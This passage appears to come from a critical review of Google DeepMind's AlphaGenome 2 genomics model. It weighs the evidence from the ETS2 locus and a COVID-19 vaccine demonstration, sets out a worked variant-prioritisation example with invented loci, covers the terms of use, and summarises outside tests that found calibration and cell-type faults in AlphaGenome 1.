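But the training measurements probably gave the model part of the answer. They cover many immune cells and may well include macrophages from studies related to this one. Unless Google DeepMind held back this part of chromosome 21, the model could have learned from them that the enhancer is open in macrophages and that *ETS2* is active in those cells. Its prediction of the cell type is therefore weaker evidence than its choice of variant. The reference genome contains only one version of each of the seven variants, so the model never trained on separate measurements for the two versions of rs2836882. It did train on randomly mutated sequences, but the target values for those were predictions from the eight earlier models, not laboratory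 measurements. The model therefore had to infer the effect of rs2836882 from patterns elsewhere in the genome.

The locus is also easier than most because people with the risk version have measurably more *ETS2* RNA in their monocytes, and this eQTL coincides with the disease signal. Most GWAS hits have no such match, and researchers most need a model for those loci. Laboratories can also grow macrophages from an ordinary blood sample, which is one reason this locus has been solved.

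### Why one success proves little

Google DeepMind could know the answer when it chose this locus, because the paper had been out for more than two years.

A single success is weaker evidence for a model when the developer can choose which case to present. Suppose, using invented numbers, that IBD has nine solved loci and a developer tries a model on all of them, then presents one success. If the model is right at 30% of loci, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. (AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of causal variants on the TenK10K benchmark, though that was a different task.) If the model is right at only 10% of loci, the chance is still 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, so seeing one success barely helps a reader tell the better model from the worse one. If the developer had picked one locus in advance and reported the result whatever it was, the same success would favour the better model by three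 to one.

Knowing the answer can also influence the analysis. A researcher has to choose which conditions to include, whether to rank variants by expression or accessibility, and how large a score must be to count. If the first combination ranks the wrong variant highest, even an honest researcher may decide that the settings were wrong and try others. There is no sign that this happened here, but readers can't rule it out without an analysis plan that Google DeepMind fixed before running the model.

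Publishing the results for all the solved loci would prevent selective reporting, but it would not correct for the fact that solved loci tend to be the easier ones.

### What a forward-looking test would require

A better test would use loci that nobody has solved, of which IBD alone has more than 200. It could work like this:

1. Researchers choose the loci by a fixed rule, such as every IBD locus where fine-mapping leaves ten or fewer candidates.
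2. They publish the model's predicted variant, gene, direction and cell type for each locus before any experiments start. They also publish the version of the model, the conditions and the threshold.
3. Laboratories that haven't seen the predictions change each candidate variant separately in living cells and measure all the nearby genes.
4. The researchers count every locus, including those where no variant passed the threshold.

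The laboratories would need to edit every candidate variant, because testing only the favoured one can't show that its neighbours have no effect. They would also need to use at least two cell types. If a variant raises a gene's expression in macrophages, the model's prediction about the cell type is right only if the effect is weaker or absent in cells where the model predicted little change. With two cell types, a locus with seven candidates would need 14 sets of edited cells, and 30 such loci would need 420.

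Simpler methods should also be run on the same loci, such as picking the top variant from fine-mapping, the nearest gene, and the cell type with the strongest enhancer mark. At the *ETS2* locus, published maps and eQTLs had already suggested everything except the variant. If these sources do as well at other loci, AlphaGenome 2 should be credited only with what it adds to them.

Thirty loci would give a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If the model were right at 20 of them, the estimate would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 83%. That is narrow enough to distinguish a model that is usually right from one that is right a tenth of the time, but too wide to tell which of two good models is better.

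A quicker version would use loci that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Google DeepMind could deposit its predictions with a journal or an independent group before the laboratories release their results. Nobody running the model would know the answers, though the test would still cover only loci that laboratories had managed to solve.

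## Applying the model to newly measured cell states

The enhancer near *ETS2* is active in ordinary monocytes, so Stankey and colleagues could find it in published maps. Other variants may act only while a cell fights an infection, takes part in inflammation or develops into another type. No catalogue of reference conditions can cover every such state, and Stankey's team alone started from 67 ways of activating macrophages. AlphaGenome 2 therefore also lets researchers define the condition with single-cell RNA data from the cells they want to study. Google DeepMind calls this expression conditioning and demonstrated it on T cells from a COVID-19 vaccine study.

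### Effects that resting cells hide

Pooling T cells can hide an effect, just as mixing all the cells in blood can. If 2% of the T cells are activated, and V2 at the invented autoimmune locus halves gene A's RNA only in those cells, the average amount of that RNA across all T cells falls by about 1%.

Separating the activated cells solves that problem but leaves few cells per person. Researchers would also struggle to sample hundreds of people at the same stage of activation, because activation after an infection lasts days or weeks and patients arrive at different points in it. They can hardly collect samples of cell states that occur only in the developing embryo.

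With expression conditioning, a study of ten people can be enough, because their cells are needed only to describe the cell state, and the sequence model predicts the variant's effect.

How much disease risk acts through such states is unclear. Reales and colleagues found that disease loci colocalised no more often with eQTLs from stimulated blood cells than with those from resting ones. Studies of stimulated cells may have been too small or used the wrong stimulus, but the result is a reason not to assume that measuring the right cell state would explain most of the unexplained loci.

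### How a sample of cells becomes a condition

AlphaGenome 2 looks up an embedding that it learned in training for a reference condition, but its cell encoder has to compute one for a researcher's own cells.

The encoder is the first half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and then restore it. The encoder turns a cell's RNA counts, which cover thousands of genes, into a short list of numbers, and the second half is trained to rebuild the counts from that list. The list has 256 numbers per cell, according to Google DeepMind. That is too few to store every gene's count separately, so the network relies on how the counts of different genes rise and fall together. Gayoso and colleagues trained their autoencoder on more than 100 million human cells, which came from 68 tissues according to Newzroom dot Africa.

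The sequence model can't use these numbers directly, because its condition embeddings came from separate training. The fourth training stage, post-training, connects the two. Gayoso and colleagues froze the sequence model and sampled single cells from a pool of 107 million human profiles, drawn from the public repository CELLxGENE and the human single-cell data used in pre-training. They then trained the system to place each cell in the sequence model's space of conditions. An activated T cell should land near other activated T cells, at a point where the frozen model's predictions from DNA match that kind of cell.

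A researcher with new data goes through three steps:

1. Choose up to 256 cells in the state of interest.
2. Let the encoder turn them into one condition.
3. Run the frozen model on the DNA with and without the variant, under that condition.

None of these steps changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Applying AlphaGenome 1 to new cell states takes more work. GenomicsxAI's *Fine-tuning AlphaGenome in native JAX/Haiku*, a guide to adapting the older model, advises researchers to check first whether the model already has a track for a similar cell type. If it doesn't, they can fine-tune it by continuing its training on data from their own cells. That takes computing power and some skill, and they then have to test whether it still predicts well.

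The encoder needs many cells because single-cell data are sparse. If an average of 0.1 RNA molecules from a gene are counted per cell, about 90% of cells will show none. A sample of 256 cells would yield about 26 counted molecules, with a typical counting error of 20%. With 25 cells, the error would be 63%. The encoder can partly compensate by using other genes whose expression rises and falls with this one's, so smaller samples are still usable for rare states.

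Newzroom dot Africa reports that the model can predict DNA accessibility or methylation, as well as RNA, for a new cell state even if the experiment measured only RNA. For expression, Google DeepMind provides a "denoised" estimate for each gene that doesn't depend on the sequencing protocol, but only for human cells and only with expression conditioning. Someone comparing their own activated T cells with the catalogue's T cells therefore needs the protocol-specific expression output, which works with both kinds of condition.

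According to Google DeepMind's documentation, the model makes predictions for the state of the cells whose data it receives. A researcher who wants to know what V2 does in activated T cells needs RNA data from activated T cells. Лищук makes the broader claim that the model can use gene activity in one cell state to forecast other states. Google DeepMind recommends starting with a reference condition, which it says is enough for most uses.

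### The COVID-19 vaccine demonstration

Лищук describes a demonstration in which Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 single-cell data that it had not trained on, from a study of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. The model distinguished T cells that the vaccine had activated from resting ones. It also predicted that a variant linked to severe COVID-19 disturbs gene activity more in the activated cells.

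A vaccine study suits this purpose because everyone's immune response starts on a known date. There is good evidence that such a study should contain activated T cells. Sureshchandra, Lewis and colleagues used single-cell RNA sequencing to study responses to mRNA vaccines, comparing people who had received two doses with people who had recovered from an infection without symptoms. They found that activated CD4-positive T cells, which coordinate immune responses, were enriched after vaccination.

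The vaccine study didn't test what any variant does in those cells, so it supports only the first half of the demonstration. The evidence for the second half, the variant's effect, is the model's own prediction. Лищук doesn't name the vaccine study, the variant or the gene, so readers can't look the variant up in existing eQTL data for stimulated T cells. It would be good independent support if those data associated the variant with a change in the gene's expression in the predicted direction, and the association was weaker in resting cells. Editing the variant in T cells and measuring the gene's expression before and after activation would provide stronger evidence.

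Whether a variant has more effect in one cell state than another also depends on the scale. If activation raises a gene's RNA tenfold and a variant lowers that RNA by 20% in both states, the variant removes ten times as much RNA in activated cells. Its log score, however, is the same in both states. Only a difference in the log score would suggest that activated cells use the altered DNA differently.

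Even a correct prediction would not show that the variant's effect in T cells contributes to severe COVID-19. T cells in the lungs of a severely ill patient are exposed to the whole virus and intense inflammation, so they may be in a different state from T cells in the blood of a healthy vaccinated person, which have been exposed to only one viral protein. Alternatively, the variant might affect the disease through lung cells or monocytes, in which case its effect in T cells would be real but irrelevant to severe COVID-19.

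### Recognising a state and predicting an effect in it

The demonstration combines two claims that need different evidence: that the model distinguishes cell states, giving activated and resting T cells different embeddings, and that it correctly predicts how a variant acts in each state.

Recognition is the easier task because activated T cells switch on well-known genes, and the encoder receives the activity of those genes as its input. Standard software for grouping cells can usually separate the two states too. The vaccine data were new to the model, but the 107 million cells in its training pool almost certainly included activated T cells from other studies. The result therefore shows that the encoder works on a new dataset, which is useful, but is weaker evidence that it works on cell states absent from its training data.

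Predicting from DNA which genes are active in a cell state is a third ability, between recognising the state and predicting a variant's effect in it. Лищук reports that AlphaGenome 2 is better than its predecessor at predicting how gene activity changes as a stem cell matures. With expression conditioning, a high score on such a test could partly reflect information copied from the input, because the encoder has already received the activity of the gene that the model is supposed to predict. Scrambling a gene's enhancers and checking whether the prediction changes would show how much the model relies on the DNA.

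No such copying can explain a correct variant effect, since the condition is identical for both versions of the sequence. But predicting a difference between two states is harder than predicting an effect in one. If the typical error of each log score is σ, and the errors in the two states have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

If the errors in the two predictions each have a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 and a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the error in the predicted difference has a standard deviation of 0.13. Suppose the true scores are −0.51 in activated cells and −0.41 in resting ones, a difference of 0.10. The model could predict both effects reasonably well and still often be wrong about which is larger.

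One correct comparison would also be weak evidence. A model with no information about activation would still predict the larger effect in activated cells about half the time, and could do so much more often if activated cells tend to get larger scores for variants in general. AlphaGenome 1 gives quantile scores, which rank a variant against common variants, but Google DeepMind confirms that AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw scores.

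Researchers can build their own baseline by scoring 1,000 common variants near active genes in both states. This takes 4,000 runs, or a little over an hour at one second per run. If the COVID-19 variant showed a larger difference between states than 990 of the common variants, the prediction would at least be unusual for the model, though it could still be wrong.

To settle that, researchers would need many variants with measured effects in both states. They could take T cells from several hundred donors, activate half of each person's cells, and map eQTLs in both halves. Variants that alter a gene's expression only after activation would be the best test cases, and variants that act equally in both states would be controls. A model that gave every variant the same score in both states would fail, however good its scores were on average. TenK10K can't be used for this because most of its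 T cells were at rest.

### Comparison with models trained on the cohort

The strongest evidence for expression conditioning comes from Gayoso and colleagues, who report that AlphaGenome 2, with conditions inferred from RNA data alone, did better on newly profiled cohorts than specialised models trained directly on those cohorts. They also say the method extends to rare cell states.

The broader model outperformed the specialised one here, even though training on the target cohort should be a large advantage. This is presumably because the rules by which cells read DNA carry over from one dataset to another. In their paper on *scooby*, a sequence model built for single-cell data, Hingerl, Martens and colleagues argue that models developed mainly for bulk data miss differences between cells and changes in cells over time. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes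 a persistent tension in this field between covering many kinds of measurement and specialising in one.

Given this comparison, a researcher with a new dataset can reasonably try AlphaGenome 2 before spending weeks training a specialised model. But the comparison only ranks the models, and the best one may still miss most effects, as AlphaGenome 2 does on TenK10K. A new cohort may also contain only familiar cell states, so success on another set of ordinary blood cells would be weak evidence that the model works on T cells in an infected lung.

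### When the condition misleads

Google DeepMind warns that if a researcher's data differ substantially from the training data, the model may fail to capture the difference. One reason is that the sequence model is frozen, so a new sample can only select a point in an existing space of conditions. A suitable point may well exist if the new state combines transcription factors that the model has learned about from other cells. But if the state depends on a factor that was inactive in all the training conditions, the model could not have learned which DNA that factor recognises in a cell, and no embedding can make up for that. Cells exposed to a new drug, some tumour cells and tissues grown in a dish seem most likely to cause problems.

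Such failures are easy to overlook because the encoder can return an embedding for almost any input. It may place a cell unlike those in its training data near the most similar training cell, and the variant scores will then look normal.

The training pool may also represent some ancestries better than others. Newzroom dot Africa points out that Google DeepMind has not said how many of the cell profiles came from people of African ancestry. An imbalance would probably matter less for the encoder than for a GWAS, because activated T cells are much alike from person to person, but researchers can't judge that without the numbers.

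Poor samples cause a different kind of error. Damaged cells leak RNA into the surrounding liquid, and this stray RNA can make a T cell appear to express monocyte genes. Breaking up a tissue to free its cells switches on stress genes such as *FOS* and *JUN*, which T cells also switch on early in activation, so a roughly handled resting T cell may look partly activated. If one laboratory processed the vaccinated samples and another the controls, the two embeddings could differ for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.

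Mixed populations are perhaps the most common danger, because the model makes one prediction for the whole sample. Take again an activity inside the network that is 2.0 with an intact attachment site and 0.5 with a damaged one, and suppose that the condition shifts it by 0 in activated T cells and by −2.5 in resting ones. After the cut-off at zero, the variant's effect is 1.5 in activated cells and nothing in resting ones. If combining cells averages these shifts, the results are

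| Activated cells in the sample | Shift | Predicted effect | True average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0% | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

At 20%, the model predicts no effect, although the effect is real in a fifth of the cells. Researchers should therefore sort cells into states first and run the model on each state separately. If they have several thousand activated T cells, they can also draw ten different samples of 256 and compare the scores. Scores that all fall between −0.45 and −0.55 would suggest a stable condition, while scores spread from −0.1 to −0.9 would suggest a mixture or too much noise. Repeating this one donor at a time shows whether the result depends on a single person's cells.

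RNA can also describe a cell's state incompletely. Memory T cells, which persist after an infection, keep some enhancers open while the genes they control are inactive. If two kinds of cell have nearly the same RNA but differ in which DNA is open, they will get nearly the same embedding, and the model will miss any variant effect that depends on the difference. Measuring DNA accessibility in a few of the samples would reveal such differences.

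An easier check is to compare the predicted expression with the expression measured in the same cells. If the predictions for activated T cells do not show expression of the genes that activation is known to switch on, the researcher should disregard the variant scores for that state.

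## How researchers have begun to use the model

Google DeepMind staff ran the AlphaGenome 2 analyses of *ETS2*, type 2 diabetes and the vaccine study. By early December 2026, less than four weeks after the release, no other group seems to have published a disease result using the model. This is unsurprising, because a laboratory that chose a variant to test on release day would probably still be growing its edited cells.

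Outside scientists have so far mostly offered comments. Besides James Lee's remark about *ETS2*, 文婷 quotes Sarah Teichmann, a professor at Cambridge and co-founder of the Human Cell Atlas. She is most excited that AlphaGenome 2 can work with new single-cell data without retraining, and can predict how variants act in a newly measured cell state even from a few cells. This describes expression conditioning fairly and explains why people who build cell atlases want to try the model. But Teichmann reports no variant or measurement of her own, so her comment isn't evidence that the predictions are right.

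### Disease research with AlphaGenome 1

Researchers have had much longer to work with AlphaGenome 1, which Google DeepMind (2025) released as a preview for non-commercial use in June 2025. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) describes AlphaGenome 1 as widely used to prioritise candidate variants. Google DeepMind does not provide a calibrated threshold for what counts as a large effect, so users choose their own.

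One use is to explain a mutation that researchers already know to be harmful. In some T-cell leukaemias, a short insertion of DNA near the gene *TAL1* creates a binding site for the transcription factor MYB. This produces a new enhancer, which switches on *TAL1* and helps drive the cancer. Laboratory work had established this years before the paper on AlphaGenome 1 reported that the model reproduced the mechanism. JBrowse's *AlphaGenome predictions* now lets readers repeat a version of the analysis in a genome browser, where they can compare the predictions with and without the insertion and see the enhancer appear. Like the *ETS2* case, this test on a solved problem shows that the model can suggest a sensible mechanism, but it told cancer researchers little new.

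The *DNM1* epilepsy variant, found with AlphaGenome Atlas, is a better example of how the predictions can contribute something new, because AlphaGenome 1's predictions came first and a laboratory then confirmed them.

A third use is to sift the results of a GWAS. In the patient-forum thread *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome 2026 Avsec et al*, a member proposed doing this for DecodeME, a GWAS of chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). The member would take the roughly 300 variants with p-values below about 10⁻⁷, use AlphaGenome 1 to score their effects on gene expression in brain tissue, and look for the largest quantile scores. These run from −1 to 1 and rank each score against those of common variants. The thread reports no results, but many researchers with a new GWAS will want to do much the same thing. This approach has two problems.

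Some large quantile scores will occur by chance. If each of the 300 variants has 20 genes within reach, there are 6,000 variant-gene pairs, and about 1% of them, or 60, would score above 0.99 or below −0.99 in a given tissue even if the variants were no different from ordinary common ones. A high quantile score can also accompany a tiny effect. One variant in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring*, a tutorial for AlphaGenome 1, has a quantile score of 0.96 for an RNA in skin, although the predicted change in that RNA is less than half a percent. Fine-mapping each locus first would help because it would leave only a few candidates to compare with the model.

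The other problem is the choice of tissue. Choosing the brain in advance is a reasonable way to limit chance findings, but a search confined to the brain can't show that the variants act there rather than elsewhere. To show that, the plan would need to include other tissues, such as immune cells, and the brain scores would have to stand out from theirs.

### From a list of variants to an experiment

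A hypothetical locus for coronary artery disease shows how the steps in Google DeepMind's documentation for AlphaGenome 2 fit together. Fine-mapping narrows the candidates to five variants, W1 to W5, which people nearly always inherit together. Two genes, C and D, are close enough for the variants to affect them. Before looking at any scores, the researcher chooses three cell types: the smooth muscle cells in the artery wall, the endothelial cells that line it, and macrophages, which build up in diseased arteries.

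AlphaGenome 2 uses positions from the current human reference genome, hg38, while many older GWAS give positions from its predecessor, hg19. Google DeepMind recommends converting these with a standard tool. An unconverted position is easy to miss because the function that predicts a variant's effect doesn't require the reference letter to match the genome at that position, so it could return a normal-looking prediction for the wrong piece of DNA. Insertions and deletions also need to be standardised, since the same change can often be written at several positions and the software doesn't do this by default.

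Next, the researcher looks up the three cell types in the catalogue of reference conditions. All three are listed, so expression conditioning is unnecessary. Each request covers one condition, but the software accepts matched lists of variants and conditions, so the researcher can submit all 15 combinations together. This takes 30 runs, because each combination needs one run with the variant and one without.

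The output needs filtering even for a short list. In the tutorial for AlphaGenome 1, four variants produce a table of 121,956 rows, and keeping only the rows for T cells reduces it to 524. AlphaGenome 2 avoids much of this because users name the conditions beforehand, but it still returns a score for every gene in range and for each version of an assay. After restricting the table to genes that encode proteins, the researcher keeps the gene with the largest change for each variant. These are the expression scores, converted to a log2 scale and with signs set to show the effect of the risk version:

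| Variant | Fine-mapping | Gene | Smooth muscle cells | Endothelial cells | Macrophages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 35% | C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| W2 | 25% | C | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.05 |
| W3 | 20% | D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| W4 | 12% | C | −0.35 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| W5 | 8% | C | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

W3 has the largest score, but this means little because the separate score for overall level shows that gene D is almost silent in macrophages with either version. Its level rises only from 0.010 to 0.019 units. W2 and W4 are more interesting. Both lower gene C by about a quarter in endothelial cells (25% and 23%), but W2's effect is almost entirely limited to those cells, while W4's is similar in all three cell types.

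To see why, the researcher plots the predicted tracks for the two versions of the sequence on top of each other. An expression score can hide the way in which a change comes about. In its tutorial for AlphaGenome 1, Google DeepMind plots the predictions for a variant on chromosome 22 and finds that the alternative version lowers the expression of *APOL4* in the colon and also makes cells skip one of the gene's exons. Something similar might be happening at W4, which lies inside gene C. The detailed scores for the two variants are:

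| Prediction | W2 | W4 | Condition | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of gene C | −0.42 | −0.38 | Endothelial cells | observed |
| Accessibility around the variant | −0.55 | 0.01 | Endothelial cells | observed |
| Histone mark of active enhancers | −0.30 | 0.00 | Endothelial cells | imputed_supported |
| Size of the change in splicing of gene C | 0.02 | 0.61 | Whole artery | observed |

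W2 seems to weaken an enhancer that endothelial cells use. W4 doesn't change how open the surrounding DNA is, but it disrupts the splicing of gene C, which would explain why its effect hardly varies between cell types. The splicing scores come from a bulk artery sample because the invented catalogue has no splicing data for endothelial cells. The histone score for W2 agrees with the accessibility score, but the researcher gives the histone score less weight because it is imputed.

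The results are stronger evidence about the gene than about the variant or the cell. If a pick multiplies a variant's fine-mapping probability by 9 and a miss multiplies it by 0.72, as in the TenK10K illustration with one control per causal variant, then counting W2 and W4 as picks gives them probabilities of 59% and 29%. These add up to an 88% probability that the risk version lowers the expression of gene C, although neither variant is close to certain. The factors are only a rough guide, because TenK10K measured blood cells and nobody knows whether the same factors would hold for artery cells. If W4 is the causal variant, the lower expression of gene C could be contributing to the disease in any of the three cell types.

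A good experiment would therefore distinguish between W2 and W4, and the cheapest one needs no editing. People who carry the risk version of W2 nearly always also carry the risk version of W4, so the laboratory can look at existing RNA data from their arteries. If their gene C RNA includes the exon as often as other people's does, the predicted mechanism for W4 is wrong. If the exon is often missing, W4 becomes the leading candidate.

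The laboratory can then edit W2 and W4 separately in endothelial and smooth muscle cells, which takes four sets of edited cells. If the model's prediction for W2 is right, changing it to the risk version will lower gene C expression in endothelial cells and barely affect it in smooth muscle cells. Changing W4 should lower expression in both. Editing W1 too would be wise, because fine-mapping favoured it and AlphaGenome 2 often misses causal variants. That would take two more sets of cells.

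### Access and terms of use

Academic researchers can do all of the computing in this example through the free API. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, written for AlphaGenome 1, describes the API as suited to analyses that need thousands of predictions and probably unsuited to those that need more than a million. Thirty runs are well within that limit, but scoring 300 variants in all 1,943 human conditions with single-cell expression data would take 1,165,800 runs. AlphaGenome 1 would need 600 to score the same variants in every tissue on its list.

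This is partly why Google DeepMind still recommends AlphaGenome 1 for scoring variants across all tissues and cell types at once. It also recommends the older model for reproducing results from the AlphaGenome 1 paper and for predicting PRO-cap, an assay that maps where cells start copying DNA into RNA and that AlphaGenome 2 doesn't predict. For other new analyses, it recommends AlphaGenome 2.

The terms of service limit what researchers can do with the API's output:

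- They can use it only for non-commercial research.
- They can't use it to make clinical decisions. A doctor could not diagnose a patient or choose a treatment on the strength of a variant score.
- They can't train machine learning models on it. This rules out building a faster imitation of AlphaGenome 2 from its predictions. Read strictly, it would also rule out training a simple classifier that takes the scores as one of its inputs, and geneticists often build such classifiers to rank variants.

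Google DeepMind directs companies to Google Cloud or a contact address, but commercial access to AlphaGenome 2 itself began as a small preview. In *AlphaGenome*, a deployment guide that predates the new model, Google Cloud warns of strict hardware and memory requirements, partly because the input is a million letters long.

Researchers can run AlphaGenome 1 on their own computers, since its weights are available on Hugging Face for non-commercial use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* also allows them to share adapted versions if they state clearly what they changed and pass on the conditions. Gayoso and colleagues plan to release the code and weights of AlphaGenome 2 only after a journal has published their paper. Until then, users must send their requests to Google. With expression conditioning, those requests include RNA data from people's cells, so a hospital laboratory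 would need to check that its patients' consent covers sending the data to Google.

Some groups have built AlphaGenome 1 into other software. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools* adds it to ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools that AI agents can call. One of the AlphaGenome tools accepts any DNA sequence of a supported length, and its description recommends it for synthetic sequences. Google DeepMind says it has not benchmarked predictions for synthetic sequences, so anyone who lets an agent use this tool should check what kind of DNA the agent submits.

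## What outside tests of the AlphaGenome models show

As of early December 2026, only Google DeepMind seems to have published results for AlphaGenome 2. Several outside groups have tested AlphaGenome 1, and a fault they found probably remains in AlphaGenome 2 if its cause does. Both models were trained on reference genomes instead of individual people's, and both score a variant by comparing two predictions. AlphaGenome 2 differs mainly in its single-cell training data and in taking the condition as an input, so the faults most likely to have been corrected are those that involve cell types.

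### Effects that differ between cell types

Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026), in *BEND 2.0*, tested how well AlphaGenome 1 predicts the effects of the same mutations in two cell lines, one from a liver cancer and one from a leukaemia. The measurements came from a reporter assay of 128 regulatory elements. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.53 for a mutation's average effect across the two lines and 0.40 for the difference in effect between them. Enformer, an older model of the same kind, reached 0.28 on the difference.

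Some of the drop from 0.53 to 0.40 is expected, because a difference between two cell lines contains the measurement errors of both. But the team also had the model choose one mutation per element to raise activity in one line without changing it in the other. They scored each choice by the rise in the target line minus any change in the other. AlphaGenome 1's choices averaged 0.38, where making no change scores zero. Choosing mutations using measurements from one set of laboratory repeats, then scoring them on another set, gave a result about 0.6 higher, so there were much better mutations than the ones the model chose.

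The DNA pieces in this assay are far shorter than any input AlphaGenome 1 accepts, so the team padded them with blank letters. Google DeepMind says it has not benchmarked heavily padded sequences, and the model might have done better with real DNA on either side.

*Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (Salomon, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test in neurons grown from stem cells. Of 38,968 variants in the reporter assay, 1,018 (2.6%) measurably changed the activity of the surrounding DNA. The paper summarises each model's performance with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen variant with an effect scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. AlphaGenome 1 and Enformer both scored 0.57 to 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5.

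A smaller model trained on DNA accessibility in the same kind of neuron had a similar AUC, but its top-scoring picks were correct more often. Averaged over levels of recall, its precision was 6.4%, compared with about 3.4% for AlphaGenome 1 and 2.6% for random picks. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaGenome 1, because Salomon and colleagues either averaged its predictions over every cell type and 11 kinds of measurement or took the largest of them. An effect confined to neurons would nearly vanish in that average.

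When the team kept AlphaGenome 1's sequence-reading part fixed and trained a new output on their own assay, the AUC rose to 0.78. The fixed part evidently contained useful information about these variants that was missing from the model's standard scores, but some of the gain must come from learning how this particular assay behaves.

AlphaGenome 2's conditioning is meant to address this weakness. Users have to name a cell type, so the effect isn't lost in an average over all tissues, and the TenK10K results suggest an improvement in blood cells. Anyone with API access could now score the same 38,968 variants in excitatory neurons to see whether the improvement extends to those cells.

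### Whether a loss at the promoter reaches the rest of the gene

A team led from the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, posted a preprint on bioRxiv in November 2026 about a different fault in AlphaGenome 1. The fault concerns promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start copying a gene into RNA. When the researchers disrupted 2,111 promoter-gene pairs in simulation, the model predicted the loss at the promoter but often not in the rest of the transcript.

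In a real cell, a gene whose only promoter stops working should lose its RNA along its whole length, because transcription never starts. Some genes have a second promoter, and for those a partial loss can be correct. The fault could arise because working promoters and intact genes occur together in the reference genome. A network could then predict RNA over an exon fairly well from the exon's own sequence, and training would seldom penalise it for giving too little weight to the promoter.

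If the predicted effect of a promoter change only partly reaches the gene's exons, that would matter for any claim about a target gene, because the expression score counts predicted RNA over the exons. Suppose that destroying a promoter cuts the predicted signal at the gene's start from 100 to 10 but the signal over its exons only from 100 to 70. On a log scale, about 15% of the effect reaches the exons. If V2 at the invented autoimmune locus lowers the signal at gene A's start by 30%, and the same share reaches the exons, the signal there falls by only 5%. V2's score would be −0.08 instead of −0.51, and a researcher would probably discard the causal variant.

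The fault could also lead researchers to the wrong gene. If predicted effects carry through from a gene's start to its exons fully at gene B but hardly at all at gene A, a variant that mainly acts on gene A may get its largest score for gene B. Researchers can guard against this by checking the predicted signal at each gene's start as well as over its exons. A clear fall at the start is a reason to keep a gene on the list, even if the signal over its exons doesn't change.

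It is unclear whether AlphaGenome 2 has this fault. For single-cell data it predicts one number per gene, which might force it to link the promoter to the gene's total. But promoters are intact in the reference genomes it learned from, and if the eight models it was distilled from had the fault, AlphaGenome 2 probably learned it from them.

### Why equal scores can mean different things

A researcher who ranks variants from many loci by raw score assumes that a score of 0.1 means the same at each of them. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, a preprint from July 2026, tested this for AlphaGenome 1. It used experiments in which a laboratory had changed every letter of 15 regulatory elements and measured the effect of each change on a reporter gene, for a total of 20,549 variants. For each element, the preprint divides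 the spread of the predicted effects by the spread of the measured ones. With a consistent scale, this ratio would be about the same everywhere, but it ranged from 0.03 to 5.79. Six of the 15 elements show the pattern:

| Gene | Distance of element from gene's start (letters) | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio | Correlation within the element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
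| *TERT* | 65 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.148 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model tends to exaggerate differences between variants close to a gene's start and understate differences between variants far from it. A score of 0.1 is about a seventh of the typical spread at *HBB* but more than 12 times the typical spread at *SORT1*. When the preprint pooled all the variants and ranked them by the size of the raw score, the AUC was about 0.56. Rescaling each score by the spread at its element raised the AUC to 0.59, but with only 15 elements the gain could easily be due to chance.

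The reporter assay probably exaggerates the problem for distant enhancers. It places the enhancer in an artificial construct with the reporter gene, whereas an enhancer 123,000 letters from its gene may be one of several that the gene uses. A change with a large effect in the assay could therefore have a smaller effect in the genome, in which case the small predicted effects would be partly right. The preprint also used the largest change in any of about 400 RNA tracks as the score, so a score could come from a different cell type than the one used in the experiment.

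The correlations in the last column may be a bigger worry. The preprint's conclusion that the model ranks variants well within a locus holds mainly for promoters. The median correlation across the 15 elements is 0.19, and none of the seven elements more than 9,000 letters from their gene has a correlation above 0.26. The median GWAS hit lies 36,000 letters from the nearest gene, in the range where the ranking was weak. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* reported that the generation of models before AlphaGenome 1 had a similar weakness, mostly failing to account for distant enhancers.

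At its best, the ranking is useful but not decisive. The C228T mutation, which is common in cancers, had the strongest measured effect of 777 variants in the *TERT* promoter. AlphaGenome 1 correctly predicted the direction of its effect and ranked it 14th, so it would make a shortlist of 20 but not one of ten.

Distance can distort comparisons at a single locus too. In a separate analysis of 12 genes, the preprint found that the typical size of a predicted expression change falls with distance d roughly as d⁻ᵏ, with k between 0.27 and 0.62. If a variant is 5,000 letters from the start of gene B and 100,000 from the start of gene A, and both genes follow the same curve, its typical score for gene B would be 20ᵏ times its typical score for gene A, or between 2.2 and 6.4 times as large. Some of that difference is correct, because nearby DNA usually matters more, but the rest would bias the model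 towards the nearest gene. Distance affects accessibility scores much less. Their spread fell only about twofold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, compared with 25-fold for RNA scores.

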